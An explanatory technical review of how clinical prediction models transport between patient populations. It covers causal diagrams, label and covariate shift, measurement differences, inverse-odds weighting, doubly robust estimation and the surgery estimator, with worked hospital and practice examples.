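
| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive tests | Risk after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.867 | 14% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.975 | 14% | 86% |

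Even if a disease registry supplied the prevalence, the team would have only one equation for two unknowns, sensitivity and specificity. Adding more tests does not solve this by itself. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results, so the practice observes seven independent frequencies, but there are 15 unknowns (the prevalence, plus seven frequencies each for people with and without the disease). If the team can assume that the tests err independently of one another, the unknowns fall to seven (the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), and a solution becomes possible. Tests that respond to the same feature of the disease often violate that assumption.

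Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a general result of this kind for models that return a set of possible diagnoses. They construct two target populations whose predictors have the same distribution, but in which the disease occurs in different patients. No method could tell the two apart from patient records without diagnoses, even with an unlimited number of them. A method that worked in both populations would therefore have to include the disease in more patients' sets than is necessary in one of them. They stress that the result applies when nothing restricts how the populations may differ. Assuming that only the prevalence has changed is one such restriction, and a selection diagram can express others.

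### The argument for predicting from causes

Because predictors that are effects of the disease make models harder to transport, a developer might prefer to use only its causes. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, argue that models using only causes are likely to transport better. They start from the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that the frequency of a cause carries no information about how the cause produces its effect.

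They compare two models for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. One uses the gene variant APOE ε4, a cause of the disease. A higher frequency of the variant in a new population is no reason to think that carriers there have a different risk, so the old model remains the best candidate. The other model uses the level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spine, which the disease alters. If high tau is more common in a new population, the likely reason is that the disease is more common. A patient with high tau then also has a higher risk, as with the positive test in the clinic and the practice, and the old model is probably miscalibrated. A simulation in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (Fehr et al., 2023) found the same contrast between causes and effects.

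The argument depends on a correct graph, in which the predictor directly causes the disease and the two have no hidden common cause. Piccininni and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The mechanism must also be the same in both populations, which the principle does not guarantee. A change in the variant's frequency gives no information about carriers' risk, so that risk may also have changed.

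Causes missing from the model can change that risk, as smoking did in the earlier examples. For instance, if carriers in the new population are older, more of them will have Alzheimer's disease, even though the biology is the same.

When a disease becomes more common for an unrecorded reason, a model based on its causes can be a worse choice than one based on its consequences. During a pneumonia outbreak, patients' ages stay the same, so a model that uses only age predicts the same risks as before. A model based on X-rays will also be miscalibrated, but it will flag more patients, and the team can use the increase to estimate the new prevalence and correct the predicted risks. The team can't make a similar correction to the age model without outcome data.

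Leaving out effects can also remove most of a diagnostic model's value. Ploddi and colleagues consider a rule of selecting only causes "not useful in diagnostic prediction", where doctors infer the disease from its symptoms. They attribute this rule to Piccininni and colleagues, but the second half of that paper recommends a different set, the outcome's Markov boundary, also called the Markov blanket. In a causal graph, this set contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In 100,000 simulated datasets, a model using the blanket was slightly better calibrated than one using only direct causes, with average calibration errors of 2.0 and 2.2 percentage points where both could be assessed. Each model was tested on data from the population in which it was developed, so the simulation does not show which set transports better. The two halves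 of the paper support different choices of predictors, and a developer has to decide how much accuracy in the source population to give up for stability elsewhere.

Another approach keeps the disease's effects as predictors but tries to remove the unstable part of their association with the disease. Ploddi and colleagues describe a method by Neto and colleagues for cases in which something else, such as a shared cause, also links the disease to its effects. The method trains the model on simulated predictors whose only association with the disease is the one the disease itself produces. Neto and colleagues found that adjusting for the other link with source data alone was not robust when selection bias had produced the shift, and that the adjustment also needed target data.

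### Effects on calibration and discrimination

The direction of prediction also affects which aspect of performance suffers when the mix of patients, or case-mix, changes. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) defines a change in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are while the mechanism producing the effects stays the same. In prognosis the predictors are the causes, so the change is a covariate shift, which leaves P(y|x) unchanged. In diagnosis the disease is the cause, so the change is a label shift, which leaves P(x|y) unchanged.

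Calibration depends on P(y|x), while discrimination depends on P(x|y) because it compares the predictors of patients with and without the outcome. A change in case-mix therefore leaves a well-calibrated prognostic model calibrated but usually alters its discrimination, whereas it usually alters a diagnostic model's calibration but leaves its discrimination unchanged.

The test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has an AUC of 0.9 in both the clinic and the practice, although the risks predicted from it are far too high in the practice. As a prognostic example, suppose the outcome occurs in 40% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. A model based on severity is calibrated whatever the mix of patients, but its AUC is 0.70 where half the patients have severe disease and 0.62 where a tenth do.

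If a third variable causes both the predictor and the outcome, neither property is stable. In the earlier smoking example, the risk of lung cancer among patients with cardiovascular disease fell from 2.8% to 1.1% between the two populations. The share of lung cancer patients who had cardiovascular disease also fell, from 19% to 15%.

To test the framework, van Amsterdam used a published review of cardiovascular models, with 1,170 external validations of 342 models. For each validation, he calculated the change in AUC relative to how far the model's original AUC was above 0.5. The variance of this change was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1), which is consistent with the framework. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, with 16 validations in total, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The review had no usable figures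 on calibration, so he could not test the framework's prediction about it.

The heart surgery model EuroSCORE is prognostic, but its calibration deteriorated while its discrimination held up. According to van Amsterdam, a change in case-mix alone would not produce this pattern in a well-calibrated model based on causes. More likely, care improved, so patients with the same predictor values became less likely to die. A prognostic model's calibration should therefore remain stable when only the case-mix changes, and a loss of calibration is a reason to look for a change in treatment, in measurement or in causes that the model omits.

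The framework leads van Amsterdam to regard a model as better proven when only its discrimination or only its calibration stays stable across test populations than when both do, because stability in both probably means the populations were too similar. The paper at one point says that stability in both "proves" the populations were too similar, which is too strong, since a footnote describes how shifts in the predictors can cancel out and leave the AUC unchanged.

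He also suggests using only causes or only effects as predictors where possible, so that one of the two properties stays dependable. He acknowledges that few diagnostic models do this, because they combine symptoms with risk factors such as age. Mixing causes and effects is not always harmful. When a difference in age accounted for the difference in prevalence, the model with both age and the test stayed calibrated, while the model with the test alone did not.

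### Differences in how predictors are measured

A recorded predictor is an effect of the quantity it measures, even when that quantity is a cause of the disease. High blood pressure causes strokes, but the recorded number also depends on the cuff, the nurse and how long the patient sat still. If practices measure blood pressure differently, the diagram contains the path selection node → recorded pressure ← true pressure → stroke. Recorded pressure is a collider on this path, and the model conditions on it, so a prognostic model can fail in the same way as a diagnostic test that performs differently across settings.

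Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability*, derived a formula for how differences in measurement change the AUC of a logistic model with a continuous predictor. Their example is D-dimer, a blood marker that doctors measure in patients suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. If one setting measures D-dimer with more random error than another, the expected AUC falls. If a laboratory's readings are too high by the same amount in patients with and without a clot, the AUC stays the same. The effects of more complicated differences are hard to predict and can even include a higher AUC.

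A model's AUC (c-statistic) can stay stable while its calibration gets worse. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on the performance* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which a constant shift in the readings had no apparent effect on the AUC but made the model overestimate risk. Random error affected both AUC and calibration. When a single predictor was noisier in the validation data than in the development data, the average AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and the typical calibration slope was 0.38, where 1 is ideal. With that slope, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% would have an actual risk of about 63%.

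More precise measurement in the new setting also caused miscalibration. When the development data were noisier, the c-statistic rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the calibration slope was about 3.1, so a predicted risk of 60% would correspond to an actual risk of about 78%. Noise that was the same in both settings did not cause miscalibration, so Luijken and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference between settings rather than to measurement error itself. A model developed from unusually careful research measurements may therefore do worse in ordinary clinics than one fitted to ordinary records.

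The way doctors use a model can also make measurement error differ between patients who will have the outcome and patients who will not. Luijken and colleagues suggest that once doctors know that body weight matters to a prediction, they may weigh the patients they are worried about and rely on self-reported weight for the others. This difference in error can shift both discrimination and calibration in either direction.

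If the practice measures some of its patients by both methods, it can sometimes correct for the difference without outcome data. The reading by the source's method is then the extra covariate N, and the practice's own reading is the predictor X. Suppose that the source risk of a stroke is 20% for patients with high blood pressure and 5% for the rest. In the practice, the source's method gives a high reading for 70% of patients whose recorded pressure is high and for 10% of those whose recorded pressure is normal. The transported risk is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5% for the first group and 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5% for the second. This works only if the source's method is precise enough that the practice's reading adds no information about the risk, and if the risk at a given reading by the source's method is the same in both populations.

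## Estimating the transported model from patient data

To use the prediction formula, a team has to estimate its terms from patient records. The hospital's records contain the predictors, the extra covariates and the outcomes, while the practice's records contain the same variables except the outcomes. Two basic methods turn these records into a model whose only inputs are the predictors. The team can compute a risk for every practice patient and then average, or it can weight the hospital's patients so that they resemble the practice's.

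In the running example, the correct risks for the practice are 20.4% for statin users and 11.2% for non-users. Suppose each place supplies 2,000 records.

| Profile | Hospital patients | Hospital events | Practice patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statin, prior disease | 800 | 240 | 480 |
| Statin, no prior disease | 200 | 12 | 320 |
| No statin, prior disease | 400 | 160 | 120 |
| No statin, no prior disease | 600 | 48 | 1,080 |

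### Computing risks for the practice's patients

The regression method has three steps.

1. Fit a model to the hospital's records that predicts an event from both statin use and prior disease. Here it gives the four familiar risks of 30%, 6%, 40% and 8%.
2. Use this model to compute a risk for each practice patient.
3. Regress the computed risks on statin use alone. Among the practice's 800 statin users, 480 have a computed risk of 30% and 320 have one of 6%, so the average is 20.4%. Among the 1,200 non-users it is 11.2%.

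The last step averages over prior disease among practice patients with the same predictors, so the team does not need a separate model for P\*(n|x). But with many predictors, the regression in this step can have the wrong shape, such as a straight line where the average risk follows a curve.

The method depends mainly on the hospital's risk model. If the team left prior disease out of the model, every statin user would get a predicted risk of 25.2% and every non-user 20.8%, which are the hospital's own figures. A smaller mistake, such as using a logistic regression with no interaction, may do little harm. That regression assumes that statins multiply the odds of an event by the same factor in patients with and without prior disease, and it would give 20.3% for users and 11.3% for non-users. The danger is greatest when most practice patients have profiles that are rare at the hospital, because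 the model's fit for those profiles depends on few patients and can be poor even when its overall fit at the hospital is good.

### Weighting the hospital's patients

In the weighting method, the team pools the two sets of records and finds, for each profile, the odds that a record comes from the practice. For statin users with prior disease, these odds are 480 to 800, or 0.6. The team then weights each hospital patient by the odds for their profile. The method is called inverse-odds weighting because the weight is the inverse of the odds that a record comes from the source, the hospital.

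Multiplying the weights of all statin users, or of all non-users, by a constant does not change that group's estimated risk. The table uses weights rescaled so that each group still totals 1,000 patients.

| Profile | Odds of practice | Rescaled weight | Weighted patients | Weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statin, prior disease | 0.6 | 0.75 | 600 | 180 |
| Statin, no prior disease | 1.6 | 2 | 400 | 24 |
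| No statin, prior disease | 0.3 | 0.25 | 100 | 40 |
| No statin, no prior disease | 1.8 | 1.5 | 900 | 72 |

The weighted hospital data contain 204 events per 1,000 statin users and 112 per 1,000 non-users, which are the correct risks for the practice. The rescaled weights equal P\*(n|x)/P(n|x), so they replace the hospital's share of patients with prior disease with the practice's share. If the final model cannot fit every group separately, the team should keep the original odds, because they also make the model fit best at the predictor values most common in the practice.

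The sizes of the two samples do not matter either, because they change every weight by the same factor. This is convenient because, when the samples are drawn separately, we can estimate how a person's probability of being in the source varies with their covariates but not the probability itself (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020, *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies*).

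With more covariates, there are too many profiles to count, so the team fits a model, usually a logistic regression, to predict which population each record came from. Some machine-learning methods, such as kernel mean matching and RuLSIF (both named in the preprint by Ploddi and colleagues), estimate the ratio of the two covariate distributions directly. In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) prefer to model population membership, because estimating the two distributions separately becomes difficult with even a moderate number of covariates.

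Weighting does not need a model of risk given the extra covariates, but it goes wrong if the membership model is wrong. In the example, prior disease divides the odds of coming from the practice by six among non-users but by only 2.7 among statin users, because GPs follow a patient's history more closely than hospital doctors do when they prescribe. A logistic regression with no interaction between statin use and prior disease cannot represent this difference. Its weights would give risks of 18.1% and 12.6% instead of 20.4% and 11.2%, which shrinks the difference between the two groups by more than a third. Leaving the interaction out of the risk model caused almost no error.

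Membership models in applied work can therefore be elaborate. *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial* (2026), which transports a treatment effect, uses flexible curves for age, body mass index and smoking history, plus nine interactions, such as the one between age and smoking status.

### Combining the two methods

A doubly robust estimator uses both models and gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct. For patients with predictor value x, one version is

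estimated risk = average computed risk of practice patients + weighted average of (outcome − computed risk) among hospital patients.

The first term is the regression method's answer. The second uses the hospital's outcomes to correct it.

Suppose the weights are correct, but the risk model omits prior disease and gives every statin user a risk of 25.2%. Among the weighted hospital statin users, 20.4% have an event, so the average difference between outcome and computed risk is −4.8 percentage points. Adding this correction to 25.2% gives the correct answer, 20.4%. If instead the risk model is correct and the weights are wrong, the computed risks match the event rate within every profile, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the answer is again 20.4%. If both are wrong, because the risk model omits prior disease and the weights come from the regression with no interaction,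 the estimate is 18.1% instead of 20.4%.

When both models are slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of their errors, so halving both cuts it to about a quarter. This allows a team to use flexible machine-learning models, whose errors shrink too slowly with more data for the usual confidence intervals to be valid with either basic method alone. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) notes that earlier theory for such prediction models covered only the limit of infinitely large samples. It proves the first error bounds for samples of a given size, which also depend on the product of the two models' errors.

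This protection covers mistakes in the statistical models but not mistakes in the selection diagram. If practice patients have a different risk from hospital patients with the same predictors and extra covariates, all three methods give wrong estimates, even if those estimates agree closely.

### When weighting improves the model

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) is the standard reference for weighting a clinical prediction model. It assumes positivity, and that people with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. For simplicity, it also assumes that the model's predictors are the only covariates needed.

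The researchers tested the method in a simulation where a continuous outcome had a curved relationship with a single predictor. Each of 10,000 runs had 1,000 people, divided between the source and target populations, and high values of the predictor were more common in the target. They fitted a model with the correct curved shape and a straight-line model, each with and without weights, and compared the mean squared errors. The last column gives the error a team would estimate from source data alone.

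| Model | True error in the target | Error estimated from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Curve, unweighted | 45.8 | 22.5 |
| Curve, weighted | 46.2 | 22.8 |
| Straight line, unweighted | 66.3 | 34.5 |
| Straight line, weighted | 58.0 | 43.6 |

Weighting made the curved model slightly worse. The model already matched the true relation, which was the same in both populations, so weighting only made the fit less precise. The straight line could not match that relation everywhere, and weighting moved it closer to the data where most target patients were but worsened the fit elsewhere. The weighted line still had a larger error than the unweighted curve, so in this simulation improving the model helped more than weighting it.

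The source data also made the unweighted line look better than the weighted one (an error of 34.5 against 43.6), although the weighted line was better in the target. When the team weighted the errors in the test data as well, the estimates came within 0.1 of the true values.

Weighting has little effect on a correct model only if the model's predictors are enough for transport. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh note that their results extend easily to cases where transport needs more covariates than the model uses. In those cases, weighting matters even if the model has the right functional form. The hospital's model based on statin use is correct for the hospital, but P(y|x) differs in the practice, and only weights that account for prior disease can correct the model.

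These methods need to be adapted somewhat for predictions over several years, because some patients move away or reach the end of the study before anyone knows whether they will have an event. *Extending prediction models for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, 2023) provides methods for evaluating a model in the target when follow-up is incomplete in this way.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

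The same reasoning lets a team estimate how accurate any fixed model would be in the target, even a badly specified one. Morrison and colleagues compare three estimators. The first models the expected error for each covariate profile and averages it over target patients. The second weights the errors observed in source patients. The third is doubly robust. The prediction model's predictors can be a subset of the covariates used for the adjustment.

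The simulations measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score estimated from unadjusted source data was 12% better than the true score in the target. When the researchers left curved terms out of one of the two supporting models, the method that relied on that model was biased, but the doubly robust method was not. Leaving them out of both models biased all the methods. The doubly robust method with flexible curves in both models had a bias of 1.1%.

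They then applied the methods to a lung cancer model. The source data came from 25,825 participants in the CT arm of the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), which compared two kinds of scan for detecting lung cancer in heavy smokers. The model predicted a diagnosis within six years from age, body mass index, race, education, history of cancer and four measures of smoking. The target population was American adults who would have been eligible for the trial, represented by 189 participants in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which does not follow people to see who develops lung cancer. The trial's participants were more educated and less ethnically diverse than the target population.

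| Method | Estimated Brier score in the target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Modelling the expected error | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were substantially higher than the score from the trial data alone. Nobody knows the true score in the target, so the agreement between the methods cannot confirm that the assumptions hold. In a separate check, Morrison and colleagues split the trial artificially into a source and a target, and the adjusted estimates were close to the score calculated from the target's actual outcomes. However, they designed the split to satisfy the method's main assumption, so the check tests only the estimation.

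A higher Brier score also does not necessarily mean a worse model. A model that correctly predicts a 4% risk for everyone scores 0.038, while one that correctly predicts a 5% risk for everyone scores 0.048. In the running example, with the hospital's patients split equally between statin users and non-users, the hospital's model scores 0.177 at the hospital and 0.131 in the practice. Its score is lower in the practice because events are rarer, even though its predictions for non-users there are nearly twice the true risk. The correctly transported model scores 0.125 in the practice.

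Li, Gatsonis and colleagues, in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, estimate the AUC in the target population instead. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the event and one without, so the weighted estimate counts each pair in proportion to the product of the two patients' weights. In the running example, the hospital's model has an AUC of 0.53 at the hospital, and the weighted data correctly give 0.59 for the practice.

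More recent work relaxes some of the requirements on the data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with source outcomes that are missing because of past decisions, as when a hospital has test results only for patients whom doctors chose to test. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimators of the true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC. In its simulations under covariate shift, everyone has at least a 20% chance of a recorded outcome, and the researchers assume they know this chance exactly. Neither condition is likely to hold when a team compares two real clinics.

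If the main assumption is in doubt, a team can test how much its conclusions depend on it. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, suppose that the odds of the outcome at every covariate profile are higher or lower in the target by a fixed factor. They recalculate the model's accuracy for a range of factors, chosen from plausible values for the overall frequency of the outcome. In the running example, a factor of 1.5 would raise the frequency of events in the practice from 14.9% to 20.0%. If the doctors there are sure that fewer than a fifth of their patients will have an event, the team can ignore larger factors. For yes-or-no outcomes, the doubly robust estimator is protected in this analysis only against a wrong membership model, not a wrong risk model, because the correction also uses the risk model.

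### When the target's records are incomplete

A practice may be unwilling to share individual records but able to supply averages. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) builds on entropy balancing, which chooses the most even weights that make the source averages match the target's. The paper uses this approach to estimate average outcomes, including mortality in each of 24 months.

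Averages alone may not be enough to predict individual risk. Suppose the practice reports only that 40% of its patients take a statin and 30% have prior disease. Entropy balancing would match both figures but keep the hospital's association between them, which is weaker than the practice's. It would give risks of 18.5% for statin users and 12.9% for non-users. The estimated overall frequency of events would be 15.1%, close to the correct 14.9%, so the method estimates the population average much better than individual risks. If the practice also reported the share of patients who both take a statin and have prior disease, the weights would be correct.

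The practice might instead have outcomes but no records of an important covariate. Zhao and Deng (2026), in *Doubly robust target inference for generalized linear regression with completely missing covariates*, show how to fit a model that includes the missing covariate by using source data on it. They assume that, among people with the same outcome and other covariates, the missing covariate has the same distribution in both populations. The running example violates this assumption. Of the statin users who have an event, 95% have prior disease at the hospital and 88% in the practice, although the mechanism of the event is the same in both places. A team would need a different selection diagram to justify the method.

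### Too few comparable patients

A team can check positivity (whether every profile in the target also occurs in the source) without outcome data from the target, but it needs those data to check the assumption about outcomes. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* cautions that checking positivity becomes difficult with many covariates.

A profile can also be present but so rare that a few patients receive very large weights. The resulting loss of precision is commonly measured by the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is roughly how many equally weighted patients would give an equally precise estimate. In the running example, the effective sample size is 800 for the hospital's 1,000 statin users and 727 for its 1,000 non-users.

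Now suppose that only 10 of the hospital's 1,000 statin users have no prior disease. Such patients still make up 40% of the practice's statin users, so each of the ten gets a weight of 40, and each of the other 990 gets a weight of 0.61. The effective sample size falls to 61. The true risk for statin users is still 20.4%, but the estimate will be about 18% if none of the ten has an event, 22% if one does, and 26% if two do. With a risk of 6%, the chance that none of them has an event is better than even.

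Many researchers limit the largest weights. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* (2024), which transports the effect of screening from the NLST to a national survey, trims weights at the 99th percentile. Trimming makes estimates less variable but moves them back towards the source population's value. If the team capped the ten patients' weights at 10, the estimated risk would be about 27%, much closer to the hospital's 29.8% than to the correct figure.

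Regression can hide the problem. If the risk model has no interaction between statin use and prior disease, it can estimate the risk for statin users without prior disease from the many non-users in the data. The estimate will be steadier than the weighted one, but it assumes that prior disease has the same effect on the odds in both groups, and ten patients are too few to test this well. If the hospital had no such patients, both methods would still produce a number. Weighting would give all statin users the 30% risk of those with prior disease, because there would be nobody else to weight. Without a further assumption, the team could only put bounds on the risk.

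Inspecting the weights can therefore reveal patient profiles that are rare at the hospital, but not ones that are absent there. The tutorial *Transporting* (2025) lists being able to examine the size and distribution of the weights as a strength of inverse-odds weighting. It also plots the estimated probabilities of membership for the two populations before and after weighting. A team should make such plots even if it intends to use regression, and look for practice patients with no counterparts at the hospital.

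Real populations can differ so much that weighting for one covariate greatly reduces the effective sample size. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* compares 4,052 mothers who joined an Italian internet study with nearly 27,000 births in the same region. Only 4.2% of the study's mothers (171 women) had a low level of education, compared with 25.2% in the region. Weighting for education alone would give each of these women a weight of about 6 and reduce the effective sample size to about 1,770. Also adjusting for age and number of previous children would usually reduce it further.

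Analysts can also respond to poor overlap by changing the target. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) does this for treatment effects by altering the target distribution of only some covariates, instead of discarding people or altering the distribution of every covariate. *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects* (2026) keeps the target and uses fewer covariates in the weights, which requires additional assumptions about which ones matter. For a prediction model, the simplest change is to restrict which patients it is used for. If the hospital treated nobody over 90, the practice can still use the model for its younger patients, because their predictions do not depend on the missing profiles.

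### Separate populations with shared profiles

Weighting can help transport a model even when the development and target populations share no patients. Ploddi and colleagues define transportability as maintaining performance in a target population that is "distinct (non-overlapping)" from the one used to develop the model, and their review lists weighting among the methods for transporting a model to a specific target. Their definition rules out shared patients, but the overlap that weighting requires, called positivity, is in covariate profiles. In the running example, the hospital and the practice need not have any patients in common. All four profiles occur in both, and the weighted hospital data give exactly the right risks.

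Weighting can fail even when most people belong to both populations. If the source is everyone under 65 in a town and the target is the whole town, the source has no data on older people, and weighting cannot supply them. Colnet and colleagues observe that some researchers use the word "transportability" only when the target includes people who could not have entered the source study, while those who work with causal graphs use it for any two distinct populations. They add that, if the populations share the relevant profiles, the same estimators work for a separate target population as for the wider population from which a study drew a biased sample.

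## What can be done when no transport formula exists

A transport formula may not exist because a selection node points to the outcome, or because an unrecorded common cause leaves open a path from a selection node to the outcome. Sometimes a formula exists, but nobody has the data it requires. The table lists the remaining options in roughly the order a team would try them.

| Option | Data needed from the target | What the team gives up |
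|---|---|---|
| Drop predictors | None | The information in those predictors |
| Use the surgery estimator | None | Exact calibration in any particular population |
| Calculate bounds | None, or covariates only | A single figure for the risk |
| Add another source | None, or covariates only | Simplicity, since each source needs its own diagram |
| Update the model | Outcomes | The time needed to collect them |

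### Dropping predictors until the rest transport

If the full set of predictors does not transport, a smaller set might. The team can remove predictors until the remaining ones d-separate the outcome from every selection node. The source risks given those predictors then hold in the target.

This can discard a lot of information. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) illustrates this with a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves the pain. Smoking, which is unrecorded, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so a selection node points to aspirin use.

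Using aspirin as a predictor opens the path selection node → aspirin ← smoking → cancer. Conditioning on chest pain alone opens the same path, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. The empty set is therefore the only set of predictors that transports.

Some invented figures illustrate the drawback. Half the patients smoke. Cancer is present in 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, so 20% of all patients have it. Doctors in the source population give aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. Chest pain is distributed as follows:

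| | On aspirin | Not on aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain in patients with cancer | 60% | 80% |
| Chest pain in patients without cancer | 10% | 20% |

A model with both predictors has an AUC of 0.81 in the source. The model that transports has no predictors, so it gives every patient a risk of 20% and has an AUC of 0.5. If the hospital had also recorded age, the team could have kept age as a predictor and retained some discrimination. But if a selection node points to the outcome, even the model without predictors fails to transport, because the overall frequency of the outcome may also have changed.

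### The surgery estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues' alternative, the surgery estimator, keeps the information in chest pain and aspirin but removes the influence of prescribing habits. The method, named for the arrows it cuts out of the diagram, has four steps.

1. List the changeable predictors, meaning those with a selection node. If a selection node points to an unrecorded variable, list the recorded variables that it affects instead.
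2. Replace conditioning on these predictors with an intervention that sets each one to the value the patient already has. In the example, P(cancer|pain, aspirin) becomes P(cancer|pain, do(aspirin)). This changes only the calculation, not the patient's treatment. It deletes the arrows into aspirin use, including the one from the selection node, so the result is the same in every population that fits the diagram.
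3. Check whether the source records are enough to calculate this quantity. An existing algorithm does this and returns an expression without the do-operator whenever one exists.
4. Repeat the check for every subset of the other predictors. Among the versions that pass, choose the one with the lowest error in source data held back for testing.

In the example, the expression is P(cancer) × P(pain|cancer, aspirin), rescaled so that the probabilities of having and not having cancer add up to one. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, the products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for cancer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no cancer, so the risk of cancer is 60%. For one who does not take aspirin, the risk is 50%.

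The next table compares these figures with the true risks in the source and in two possible targets. In target A, doctors prescribe aspirin without regard to smoking. In target B, they give it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers.

| Patients with chest pain | Surgery estimator | True risk in the source | True risk in target A | True risk in target B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On aspirin | 60% | 68% | 60% | 49% |
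| Not on aspirin | 50% | 39% | 50% | 58% |

An ordinary model fitted to the source would predict 68% and 39% in every population, and in target B both predictions would be off by 19 percentage points. The surgery estimator is never off by more than 11 points, but it is exactly right only where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking, which may not be true of any real hospital. Its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.120 in the source and 0.117 in target B, compared with 0.117 and 0.126 for the ordinary model. Predicting a 20% risk for everyone scores 0.160 in all three populations.

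Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a surgery estimator exists whenever some subset of the predictors transports, and in some cases where no subset does. None exists in the earlier example with unrecorded healthy habits, because the quantity in step 2 depends on the effect of statins, which the hospital cannot estimate without a trial.

### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

If a selection node points to the outcome, the surgery estimator leaves out the outcome's mechanism and uses only the outcome's effects. In the aspirin example, it drops P(cancer) and rescales P(pain|cancer, aspirin). When the disease is recorded only as present or absent, this is the same as assuming that half of all patients have it.

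The predictions are then stable but can be far from the truth. For the earlier diagnostic test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the estimator would give a risk of 90% after a positive result in any population. The true risk was 79% in the specialist clinic and 32% in the general practice. If the practice can work out its prevalence of 5% from the share of positive tests, multiplying the odds by 5/95 corrects the 90% to 32%.

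A prognostic model usually has no predictors that are effects of the outcome, so it has no surgery estimator if the outcome's mechanism has changed.

### Tests of the surgery estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin diagram with continuous variables and compared three methods on 50,000 test populations. The surgery estimator's error stayed nearly constant as prescribing changed. Ordinary regression had the lowest error in populations similar to the training data, but its error grew quickly elsewhere. The third method searches for a subset of predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same in several source populations. It should have chosen no predictors, but in 70% of runs it kept them all. When the researchers varied the mechanism of the outcome instead, the surgery estimator was again the only stable method.

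In these simulations, the surgery estimator used the correct diagram and the shifts were very large. The coefficient linking smoking to aspirin ranged from −100 to 100 in the test populations, while the training values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

The test on real data used 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme. The researchers predicted the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They drew a plausible diagram in which the season changes the mechanisms of the weather variables, then trained on three seasons of a year and tested on the fourth. The surgery estimator had the lowest mean squared error of four methods in three of the eight tests. When tested on the third season, it had a lower error than ordinary regression in the first year (29.9 against 32.2) but a much higher one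 in the second (54.8 against 47.7).

The surgery estimator's error averaged 34.7 over all eight tests, slightly worse than ordinary regression's 33.9. The subset search averaged 38.3. Anchor regression, which protects only against shifts of limited size, had the lowest average error, 33.5. Ploddi and colleagues report that the surgery estimator consistently outperformed ordinary regression in the more volatile seasons, but the 54.8 is an exception. Neither experiment used patient data, so they give little indication of how the method would perform in a clinic.

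### Choosing which stable information to use

Step 4 chooses the version with the lowest error in the source. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can select the wrong version, and that using all the stable information is not always safest. The problem can arise when the disease affects a changeable variable, such as treatment, and both affect a third variable.

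Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease, and that hospitals differ in how the disease affects doctors' use of a drug. With the drug, 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it get a rash. Without the drug, half of patients get a rash whether or not they have the disease. The surgery estimator assigns treated patients a risk of 69% if they have a rash and 2.7% if they do not, and assigns untreated patients 20%. At a hospital that gives the drug only to patients without the disease, every patient assigned a risk of 69% is free of the disease. The Brier score there is 0.167, worse than the 0.160 from assigning everyone a risk of 20%.

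Liu and colleagues therefore estimate each version's worst-case error by letting the changeable variables respond to their causes in any way, and choose the version with the smallest. They tested this by predicting a questionnaire score of Alzheimer's severity from biomarkers and the volumes of brain regions. Their estimates ranked the versions in the same order as the largest error across patient groups, but the error in the source data did not. The method assumes that the outcome's mechanism is the same everywhere, that there are no unrecorded common causes, and that the source populations already differ in every mechanism that may change.

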